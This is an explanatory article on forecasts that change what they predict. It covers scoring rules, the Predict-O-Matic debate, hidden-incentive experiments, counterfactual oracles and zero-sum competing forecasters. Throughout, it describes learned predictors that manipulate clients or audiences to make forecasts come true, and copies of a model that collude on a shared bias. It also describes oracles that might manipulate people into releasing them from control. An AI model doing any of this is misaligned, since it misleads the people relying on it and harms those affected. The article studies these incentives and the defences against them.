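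For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes if the curve's steepness has a known limit. But the rule has to make accuracy count exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert might have to earn millions of dollars for a good forecast near two thirds and a few cents for one near a half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the gap.

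Several different forecasts may also each be correct if published, which gives even an honest forecaster a reason to prefer some of them. In one example of a bank run, this is true of 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score of a correct forecast is p(1 − p), where lower is better, so 60% scores 0.24 and the other two score 0.09. If the forecaster can publish any number, 100% has the best expected score, even though a run then follows only 94.6% of the time.

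Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. Real audiences don't react at random, so this average shows only that large errors don't require a carefully chosen example. All of these results assume the forecaster already knows the response curve.

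A forecaster can also steer people by advising them on their options. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. If the forecaster announces a terrible jam there, every driver takes Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecast for Route B is accurate, and nobody finds out that the one for Route A was false.

In their numerical example, a client chooses between two options, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with 25%. The client picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the client picks the first option, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the client picks the second, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The false forecast halves the client's chance of success, but only the forecast for the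 second option can be checked, and it is correct.

### Two ways to learn from the same outcomes

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a reason to use its influence to make its forecasts come true. Whether a trained model would learn to do this depends on how it is trained.

*Gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts a forecast in the direction that would have reduced the error on the recorded outcome. With the outcome *y* held fixed, the slope of the squared error (p − y)² is 2(p − y). Averaged over many events, the adjustment is proportional to p − r(p), so it stops only at a correct forecast. Other methods compare the scores that different forecasts actually earned, which include any effect the forecasts had on the outcomes.

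The two approaches can lead in opposite directions. Suppose a model first publishes 30% for the bank. The bank then fails 38% of the time, so gradient descent raises the forecast, and keeps raising it until it reaches 50%, the forecast with the worst possible score. A method that compares the scores of 29% and 31% will move to 29%, which scores slightly better, and continue step by step down to 0%.

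Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several methods, including repeated gradient descent, lead to correct forecasts under suitable conditions. These methods hold the outcome fixed while they improve the forecast. If there are several correct forecasts, the one they reach depends on where they start, not on which one scores best.

### Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019, AI theory researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a powerful prediction machine trained by something like gradient descent. The story raised the worry that such a machine might start making self-fulfilling prophecies even though nobody had designed it to. Two days later, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) argued in reply that the machine would not do this by default.

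John_Maxwell's reply compares learning algorithms to dualists, who think of the mind as separate from the physical world. If a developer gives an algorithm data about itself, it looks for patterns in them as in any other data. Its model of the world might include an object called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but nothing would identify that object as the machine itself. To use its influence, the machine would have to take its own forecast into account before finishing it. John_Maxwell imagines a stock analyst who is about to call a share overvalued, realises that the column will make investors sell, and looks for a column that would still be true after publication. Ordinary prediction doesn't include this extra check.

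One commenter, evhub, doubted that the machine would remain so unaware of itself. Training tends to favour simple models, and if a model has to represent its own behaviour anyway, the simplest way could be to reuse the mechanism that produces its forecasts. John_Maxwell replied that a model might easily predict itself this way without recognising itself as an entity, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

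Lukas Finnveden's objection applies whatever the machine knows about itself. He agreed that if developers train it on a fixed set of old questions and then stop, it will probably behave as a dualist. But they might instead let it forecast real events, wait for the outcomes and train it on the results. Versions of the machine whose forecasts come true would then do better, including those whose forecasts come true because people acted on them. The developers might think they were doing ordinary supervised learning, where the answers are fixed, but they would have built something closer to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from the consequences of what it does. John_Maxwell replied that this was not the design he had in mind.

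Finnveden expected such a forecaster to search for fixed points. The bank example suggests the result could be worse, because training that compares realised scores favours forecasts of 0% and 100%, which aren't fixed points.

Demski added that a forecaster can arrive at self-fulfilling predictions without searching for them. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and they become even more likely to follow its next predictions. This makes the person more predictable, although that is not a goal of either the person or the machine.

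Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, gave this a mathematical form. In each round, a machine predicts either A or B. If it predicts B, then B happens. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. The machine doesn't account for the effect of its predictions. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts them at those rates. Suppose it begins by predicting B in 10% of rounds. B then happens in 10.9% of rounds, because 1% of the predictions of A fail, so the machine starts predicting B more often. If it re-estimates from fresh data each time, the share of A falls by 1% of its current value with every update and halves after about 69 updates. In the end the machine always predicts B, so B always happens.

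By then its accuracy has reached 100%, and as in Naito and Shirado's box game, it rose because the outcomes changed. Kosoy's machine changes the world even though it holds the outcome fixed when it learns, so that precaution doesn't stop a forecaster from influencing what it forecasts. It only means that the score doesn't determine the direction of the change.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

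*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how the choice of training method affects what a learner does with its influence. It calls an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it with enough training.

Their first test used a very simple program that had to predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each was zero. But whenever the program predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other lost all its randomness in the next round. Such a prediction added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and made one of the next two numbers trivial to predict. A program that only tries to predict well would not make such a prediction.

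With ordinary gradient descent, programs almost always ignored the chance to make later tasks easier by predicting falsely. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many more programs then made the false prediction, especially when the population was large and the intervals between replacements were short. A program that happened to predict too high had easier tasks afterwards, so it scored well and was copied. The measure of accuracy was the same with and without population-based training, and none of the programs could have had any concept of itself.

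The second test was a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers wanted programs that considered only the current round, and such programs should never cooperate. Population-based training again led many programs to cooperate.

In three of five runs, a standard method called Q-learning also cooperated, about 80–90% of the time, even though it had no population to select from and was set to ignore future rewards. The cause was a statistical accident. The program usually repeated its last move, so most of its data on cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. It therefore attributed the reward for its previous move to the current one.

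Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that learned to predict which articles users would click on. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. Eventually one type of user usually dominated. These extra changes appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60%, so weaker predictors seem not to have learned to improve their accuracy by influencing users.

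As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the two small tests but failed in the news simulation.

These experiments show that changing the training method can turn an honest predictor into one that steers outcomes, even if the reward stays the same. But the researchers built in the opportunities to steer, and the learners were tiny, so the results don't show how often a large language model would find such an opportunity among real forecasting questions.

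### What this implies for language models

No comparable test on a language model seems to have been published, but developers already train models for accuracy. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the Brier score, to train a 35-billion-parameter model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions. The model's calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to make fewer search attempts per question, down from 3.8 to 2.25.

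A model trained this way learns from the scores its answers receive, so in principle it could learn to influence the outcomes it forecasts. It couldn't here, because the questions were already settled and its forecasts couldn't affect them. Training on questions that are still open would remove that safeguard, though perhaps only in part, because the training method compares several answers to the same question. If all of them are scored against the one outcome that occurred, most of the benefit of having changed that outcome cancels out.

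Developers could also introduce the problem without changing how they train. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists economic competition among the possible causes. Suppose one company honestly publishes 50% for each bank it covers, and another always publishes 0%. If both have the influence in the bank example, the first will average a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a better score of 0.20. Clients who compare track records will move to the second company, even if neither company has thought about its influence.

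Another possibility is that a model trained only on historical data is later used in a setting where it has information that it can affect the outcome. If it has learned to choose the forecast with the best expected score, it might continue to do so and include its own effect in the calculation. Training on settled questions doesn't require the model to learn to choose forecasts this way, since reporting the most likely frequency earns the same reward.

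### What blindness costs and what it prevents

A forecaster that doesn't know its own effect on outcomes can't deliberately use it, which is a reason to be careful about fixing the blindness described in the earlier sections. The table compares three forecasters. It assumes that the blind one has records only from times when nobody published a forecast, and that publishing no forecast has the same effect as publishing a forecast of zero.

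| Forecaster | Hospital: published | Hospital: true probability | Bank: published | Bank: true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to its influence | 90% | 36% | 20% | 32% |
| Aware of it and honest | 56.25% | 56.25% | 50% | 50% |
| Aware of it and seeking the best score | 54.5% | 57.3% | 0% or 100% | 20% or 80% |

In the hospital example, a forecaster that ignores its own influence is wrong by 54 points, while one that steers the outcome is wrong by less than three. In the bank example, the forecaster that ignores its influence is wrong by 12 points and the one that steers is wrong by 20, and it may also push most of the banks it covers into failure. So a forecaster's awareness of its influence is most useful where people act against the forecast and most dangerous where they follow it.

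Keeping a forecaster blind to its own influence removes only one way it can do harm. A hospital that withholds radiotherapy because of a forecast can cause deaths even if the model has no information about its own use, and Kosoy's machine drove A out of existence without detecting that it had done so. Blindness may also be hard to preserve. Training on old data is a common way to keep these incentives hidden, but Krueger and colleagues warn that it can fail if developers change whatever is hiding the incentives without knowing that it does so.

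Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that developers can build a predictor that accounts for its own influence without becoming manipulative. Their proposed predictor, which they call *disinterested*, would forecast the effects of its own answers much as it would forecast the effects of anyone else's actions, but training would never reward it for those effects. It would learn from a fixed set of data, and developers would not use the results of its published answers to correct it or to choose between versions of it. They prove that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold, including that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce.

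Under the proposal, the predictor never learns from the results of its own forecasts, so it can't discover the response curve by retraining, which the health office relied on. It has to use other evidence, such as people's reactions to other forecasters, to work out how they will react to its own forecasts. As earlier sections showed, such evidence may reveal little.

A predictor with no stake in the outcome may still face a choice that accuracy can't settle. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate if given. By choosing one, the predictor sets the company's chances, though the question gives it no basis for the choice, and a capable system could learn to use that freedom for its own ends.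 Asking how likely success would be if nobody read the answer would avoid the choice, but Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because the founder will read it.

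## Ways to forecast despite the feedback

If a founder shares a forecast of her startup's success with her investors, several different forecasts may be correct, because the investors' reaction can affect whether it succeeds. She could instead ask how likely success is if the investors put in another million dollars, and how likely it is if they don't. Their reaction to the forecast then matters much less, because each question already specifies whether they invest.

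### Forecasting each possible response

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome for a stated action or event. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they project global temperatures for several levels of future pollution. Boeken and colleagues show that a pair of conditional forecasts can be correct in the lockdown example, where no single probability was correct because the government acts whenever the published probability of an outbreak exceeds 50%. The office publishes a 100% chance of an outbreak without a lockdown and a 0% chance with one. The government orders a lockdown because it has the lower risk, and no outbreak follows. Both forecasts are correct, including the one for the option the government rejected.

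This works because the forecast influences the outbreak only through the government's decision. Once the decision is given, publishing a different forecast *F* makes no further difference:

P(outbreak | decision, do(publish F)) = P(outbreak | decision).

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome *forecast-invariant* when this equation holds. They prove that the equation holds if, in a diagram of causes and effects, the stated response blocks every path connecting the forecast to the outcome. If a path stays open, at least one situation that fits the diagram has no correct conditional forecast, though others may have one.

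Forecasters can easily write a condition that misses one of the ways their forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the office publishes "90% unless the government orders a lockdown", and people who read this stay home without waiting for an order. The risk drops to 36% even though the government does nothing. The forecast was wrong because its condition covered the government's response but not the public's.

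The office could instead make its forecast conditional on the public's behaviour. In the hospital example, if a share *h* of people stay home, the risk of overflow is 0.9 − 0.6*h*, whatever made them stay. The office can therefore publish that the risk is 90% if nobody stays home, 60% if half do and 30% if everyone does. These numbers are correct however many people read them, so this format suits a language model that doesn't know its audience.

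A reader who wants to know what will happen still has to know *h*, which depends on the forecast. The conditional forecast covers the medical question but not how people will behave, so it is most useful to someone who controls the condition, such as a government considering a lockdown.

Forecasters can also predict less far ahead, which leaves people less time to react and change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that looked only a short way ahead, so that new health measures would have little effect on the numbers. But forecasting less far ahead also gives hospitals less time to prepare.

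### When the reason for an action matters

A conditional forecast can mislead someone who uses it to choose an action, because the reasons people usually take that action may also affect the outcome. Statisticians call this *confounding*.

Suppose a party has to nominate either Smith or Jones. Smith's campaign is equally likely to be in good or bad shape. She would win the general election 70% of the time if it is in good shape and 30% of the time if it is in bad shape. Party insiders can tell which, and they nominate her 90% of the time in the good case and 10% of the time in the bad one. A nomination is therefore a sign that her campaign is doing well, and her chance of winning given that the party nominates her is

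0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%.

If the party nominated Smith regardless of the state of her campaign, her chance of winning would be only 50%. Suppose Jones would win 55% of the time in any case. A party chair who compared Smith's 66% with Jones's 55%, and pushed Smith's nomination through without asking about her campaign, would be picking the weaker candidate.

This confounding also makes the forecast performative again. If the party starts to nominate Smith because of the 66% forecast, nominations no longer depend on the state of her campaign, and she wins only half the time. The forecast changed how nominations relate to the state of her campaign without changing her chances in either case. For this reason, Boeken and colleagues assume in their basic result that nothing influences both the response and the outcome.

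The chair needs to know how likely Smith would be to win if the party set aside its usual reasons and nominated her, which is a causal question. The company FutureSearch added explicitly causal questions in 2026. Such questions are hard to score. As long as insiders choose nominees in the usual way, Smith wins 66% of the elections she enters, so a forecaster who says 66% has an expected Brier score of 0.224, while one who gives the correct causal answer of 50% scores worse, at 0.25.

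The party could reward the causal answer by sometimes choosing its nominee at random, since a random choice carries no information about the campaign. A 2011 scheme that Boeken and colleagues discuss uses random choice and divides each score by the probability of the chosen option. If the party picks an option only 5% of the time, the score for that option is multiplied by twenty, so the forecaster has as much reason to be accurate about it as about any other. However, *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that decision makers often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option, even with a small probability.

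### Learning how people react

A health office that wants to publish one number has to know the response curve. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest learning it by *predicting from predictions*. For each case, an organisation records the conditions, the forecast it published and the outcome. It then fits a second model to predict the outcome from the conditions and the published forecast. Before publishing a new forecast, it enters that number into the second model to get a predicted outcome. If it enters 56% and the model returns 56%, the forecast is a fixed point.

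The second model can find the effect of the forecasts only if something distinguishes it from the effect of the conditions. One way to tell them apart is to compare cases on either side of a cutoff. Another works if the old forecasting rule was more complicated than the direct effect of the conditions. Suppose the risk of overflow rises in a straight line with the number of early cases, but the old rule also used the square of that number. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from people reacting to the forecasts. This reasoning fails if the direct effect was also curved, and the records may not reveal the mistake.

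Random measurement error can also help researchers estimate how predictions affect outcomes. A college may predict students' performance from a test score that measures their ability imperfectly. Two equally able students can then get different predictions because one had a bad day, and a difference in their later performance may be due to those predictions. Researchers need to know how noisy the test is to use this method.

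Varying the forecasts at random requires the fewest assumptions. Suppose 400 similar towns, each with its own hospital, face a wave of infections, and people react as in the hospital example. The health office tosses a coin for each town and publishes a forecast of either 40% or 60%.

| Published forecast | Towns | Expected overflows | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 132 | 66% |
| 60% | 200 | 108 | 54% |

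The forecast went up by 20 points and the risk fell by 12, so the slope is −0.6. A line through the two results gives r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, and the correct forecast is 56.25%.

In practice, chance would make these results less precise. With 400 towns, the typical error in the slope would be about 0.24, or 40% of the slope. The typical error in the estimate of the correct forecast would be only about two percentage points, because that forecast lies between the two numbers the office tried. So the office can use the experiment to decide what to publish even if it gets a poor estimate of the strength of the reaction.

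The experiment also harms people. It leads to an expected 240 overflows, compared with 225 if the office had already known the correct forecast and published it everywhere. The towns that got the reassuring number bear all of the increase. People may also trust the office less if they find out that it chose their numbers by coin toss. The office could reduce the harm by publishing 54% and 58% instead, but with a gap five times smaller, it would need about 25 times as many towns to measure the slope equally well. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that even slight random variation was enough in a simulation, but that simulation had 200,000 records.

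Lending is a similar example. If a bank randomised its predictions of who will repay, it would in effect assign interest rates at random, which regulation can prevent. Some organisations already add random noise to their predictions to protect people's privacy, and researchers could use that noise to study how people react to predictions without running a separate experiment.

By varying its forecasts at random, the office learns only how people react to the kinds of forecast it tried. Reactions to 40% and 60% are a poor guide to reactions to 95%, which might cause panic. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a prediction model gradually. Their method also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. If people in a town that got a 40% forecast hear about the 60% forecast next door, they may stay home too, and the office will underestimate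 the effect of changing its forecast everywhere.

### Keeping the forecast from the public

The office could avoid the feedback by keeping its forecast secret. It could seal each forecast in a dated envelope and open it after the wave, so that anyone could check its accuracy but nobody would be warned beforehand. The extrapolated forecast of 90% would then be right, but without the warning, hospitals would overflow in 54 more waves out of every hundred than if the office had published it.

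A forecast can be shared with people who can't affect the outcome. An insurer, for example, could use a private forecast of hospital overflow to decide how much money to set aside. But a hospital manager who used it to add beds would change the outcome, even if nobody else saw the forecast. Naito and Shirado's box game also suggested that even a secret forecast can affect people who know it exists.

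Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an AI system that publishes most of its answers but is scored only on those that nobody reads. They were worried about an extremely capable question-answering system, or *oracle*, that might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it from human control. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's future profit.
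2. With a small probability, an *erasure* occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its session ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where *F* is the outcome, *o* is the answer, *S* is the score, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, so it has no incentive to influence them. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

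In the hospital example, the oracle would forecast 90%, which is a useful warning but a poor prediction once people read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks usually want to use the prediction to stop it from coming true. But someone who asks for a forecast of next year's budget wants a number that will still be right after it is published.

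Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody read a prediction, the company's profit was a fixed number. When people read it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the profit rises to 7.8 when people read the prediction. A prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. With training, the network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but remained substantial for those people read.

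The design also has practical drawbacks. If the office erased 2% of forecasts, it would learn from only 20 of every thousand, and those 20 towns would get no warning. In the hospital example, about 11 more hospitals would overflow. The automatic system also needs an outcome to score, so researchers who ask it whether a medical treatment will work have to be willing to test the treatment even when they haven't seen the system's answer.

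This method requires that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, instead of a world without a forecast. This would be a serious problem for a popular language model, because if a company hid one copy's answer while thousands of other copies answered the same question, the public would still react to those answers.

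*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning. Real users always get an answer, but the system chooses it as if nobody would read it. This avoids withholding warnings, but the system needs a good model of what would happen without the warnings.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. Because people always read the oracle's choice, Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking questions whose best answer stays the same after publication. Questions about rankings can fail this test, though they may look safe. Suppose someone asks which of their invented companies will earn the most. Without a forecast, the best company would earn 25 and the second best 24. If the oracle names the second and predicts a profit of 24, the forecast itself will raise that company's profit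 to 31.2 and move it into first place.

### Changing what forecasters gain

If the forecast has to be public, the person paying for it can change how they score it. Under the Brier score, a forecaster can gain by making the event less uncertain, so Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. If an event happened with frequency *f* in the *n* cases that followed a forecast of *p*, their estimate of the squared gap is

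(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for the part of the gap due to chance. In the bank example, a forecaster who announces 100% before a hundred cases can expect about 80 failures, which gives a penalty of 0.038. One who announces 50% can expect about 50 failures and a penalty very close to zero. The 100% forecast had the better Brier score.

This method requires the forecaster to make the same forecast several times under the same conditions, so it can't score a forecast of a single election. It also gives no reason to prefer one correct forecast over another, because they all have an expected penalty of zero.

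A client can instead pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out. If the earlier client, whose two options had a 50% and a 25% chance of success, pays $100 for a success, steering the client to the second option costs the forecaster $25 on average. But any forecast that leads to the right choice earns the same, so the client can't be sure the numbers are accurate. Boeken and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for accuracy that is smaller than the loss from a bad choice. With a bonus of at most $20, a forecaster who lied to steer the client to the second option would gain no more than $20 and lose an average of $25.

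This requires the client to put a value on every outcome, which can be harder than the forecasting when a choice affects many people's lives. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the client wants or how honestly they report it.

### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Rubi Hudson) proposes having two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts and scoring them against each other. Each forecaster's reward is its score minus the average score of its rivals. The rewards always add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

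With two forecasters and the Brier score, suppose the client takes an action whose true probability of success is *q*. The forecasters gave *p₁* and *p₂* for that action. The first one's expected reward is

[(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The uncertainty term q(1 − q) is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels out. If one forecaster steers the client towards a more predictable option, its rival's score improves by exactly as much as its own, so a forecaster can gain only by being closer to the truth than its rival.

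The client also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. One rule that works is to judge each option by its most favourable forecast and then choose the best option. The table applies this rule to the options with 50% and 25% chances of success. Both forecasters honestly give 25% for the second option.

| First forecaster on option 1 | Second forecaster on option 1 | Client chooses | First forecaster's expected reward |
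|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Option 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | Option 1 | −0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | Option 2 | 0 |

A forecaster who lies alone fails to steer the client and loses 0.09 to its rival. If both lie, the client takes the worse option, but either forecaster could gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the option they would most prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and all forecasters are honest about that option. He also proves that any scoring rule that guarantees this while treating forecasters, actions and outcomes symmetrically must be zero-sum. Ordinary competition for customers doesn't meet this condition, because two companies that cover different banks can both improve their records by making failures more predictable.

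The forecasters may still be wrong about options the client doesn't take, since nobody can check those forecasts. Hudson shows that the client can get honest forecasts for more options by choosing at random among those they would be willing to take.

The options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about their dishes. A forecaster could still influence which dish he orders, for example by predicting that he won't enjoy the meal, so that he picks something cheap. Adding details quickly lengthens the list of options, but the client can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half to keep. Choosing from 1,024 options this way takes only ten questions.

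Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that advised a simulated client on eight actions with eight possible outcomes. Ordinary training, which deliberately rewarded networks for influencing the client's choice, produced networks that predicted the outcomes of chosen actions well but became worse at predicting outcomes across all actions. The client's results also stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the client's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. One version, which compared two predictions from the same network, reduced manipulation faster than training in which the network had no influence on the choice.

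The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information. If one of them knows more about the second option, it can expect to beat its rival if the client chooses that option, so it may want the client to do so. In one version of his experiments, Hudson made the forecasts differ by randomly switching off parts of the network. Manipulation did not return, but he lists differing information as an open theoretical problem. The rewards also don't discourage forecasters from acting on a shared interest. If both want the client to take the second option for reasons unrelated to the score, they can both lie about the first and still break even. This could happen with two copies of one model that have the same bias.

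### Predictors that include themselves

All of these remedies come from outside the forecaster, but a forecaster could also have a model of the world that includes itself and its audience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that model themselves as part of the world. Most theory treats a learning agent's decisions as separate from the world it is learning about, whereas these *embedded* agents predict their own actions along with everything else they expect to observe. A forecaster of this kind would predict both what it will publish and how people will react.

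Such an agent starts with many hypotheses about the world and gives more weight to those that fit what it observes. If the true world is among its hypotheses, a condition called a *grain of truth*, its predictions become accurate over time, even if the world keeps changing, for example because an audience learns from previous forecasts.

The condition is difficult to meet when agents predict each other. Suppose Anna's hypotheses don't include how Ben behaves. If she adds his behaviour to them, her predictions change, and so do her actions. If Ben's hypotheses don't include her new behaviour, he has to update them, which changes his actions again. The problem resembles Morgenstern's regress, and its solution is also a fixed point. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a prediction method that can reason consistently about worlds containing other agents that use the same method. They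 also prove that their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each acts in its own best interest given its beliefs.

Nobody can build these ideal agents, because no computer can carry out the calculations. The agents also have to share a source of answers in which the fixed point is already worked out, and a health office and its public have no such source. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably not meet the grain-of-truth condition. They leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

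Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between the ideal agent and current language models, which learn to predict text that can include both observations and a model's own actions. But developers train those models on separate batches of data, whereas the ideal agent learns from one continuous history of its own interactions. They also discuss models that reason in writing about what others expect of them. This reasoning lets a model compute more but gives it no new observations, so it can't replace evidence about how the public reacts.

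An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, which might help it predict what other copies of a model will say. A copy that is about to answer 56% could infer that the others will too. The same reasoning could mislead a model that imitates health officials, if it takes its own warning as evidence that the wave is severe. An agent with accurate beliefs about how it produces its forecasts should avoid this mistake, but in the theory, agents reach such beliefs only under conditions that real models probably don't meet.

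Meulemans and colleagues prove that even an ideal agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be disastrous, and so never try anything that could correct the belief. For example, a forecaster that expected any forecast above 50% to cause panic would never publish one, and so never find out whether panic followed. An ideal agent would also need a suitable scoring rule, because understanding its influence wouldn't make it forecast honestly.

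### Which remedy suits which setting

The best approach depends on how often the event occurs, how many people see the forecast, and whether the forecaster knows how those people will react.

| Setting | Response known | Response unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent events, small audience, such as a hospital predicting survival | Forecast the outcome of each treatment | Record every forecast, and test treatments at random where this is ethical |
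| Frequent events, large audience, such as daily traffic | Publish the fixed point and check whether reactions change | Retrain in small steps, or vary the forecast between regions |
| One-off event, small audience, such as a cabinet considering a lockdown | Forecast the outcome of each option | Forecast the outcome of each option, if possible with competing forecasters |
| One-off event, large audience, such as a recession | Publish the fixed point, if there is one | Publish scenarios, or keep the forecast sealed |

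When only a few people will use a forecast, the forecaster can often list what they might do. The hospital that withheld radiotherapy would have chosen better with two forecasts for each patient, one with treatment and one without. It couldn't have made the second forecast from its own records, because every patient in them had received the treatment. For that forecast, the hospital would have needed a randomised trial, or evidence from patients elsewhere who went untreated for reasons unrelated to their prognosis.

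When the audience is large, it is impractical to list every response, but the forecaster can measure the overall reaction if the events are frequent. A traffic service that issues daily forecasts for hundreds of roads can vary them slightly and learn within weeks how traffic responds. It has to keep measuring, since drivers may stop believing the forecasts. If a few navigation companies route most of the cars, the service should treat those companies as a small audience, because one company's decision can abruptly change the overall response.

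Forecasters rarely know how people will respond to a forecast of a one-off event, since that knowledge usually comes from earlier cases. This may not matter if the audience is small. A cabinet can use forecasts for each of its options even if nobody knows which one it will choose, provided that the forecasts estimate what each option would cause and the public doesn't react to them separately. An economist forecasting the chance of a recession next year for millions of readers has fewer choices. The economist can publish one probability for the case in which households keep spending and another for the case in which they cut back, but can't reliably predict how much publishing them will change household spending.
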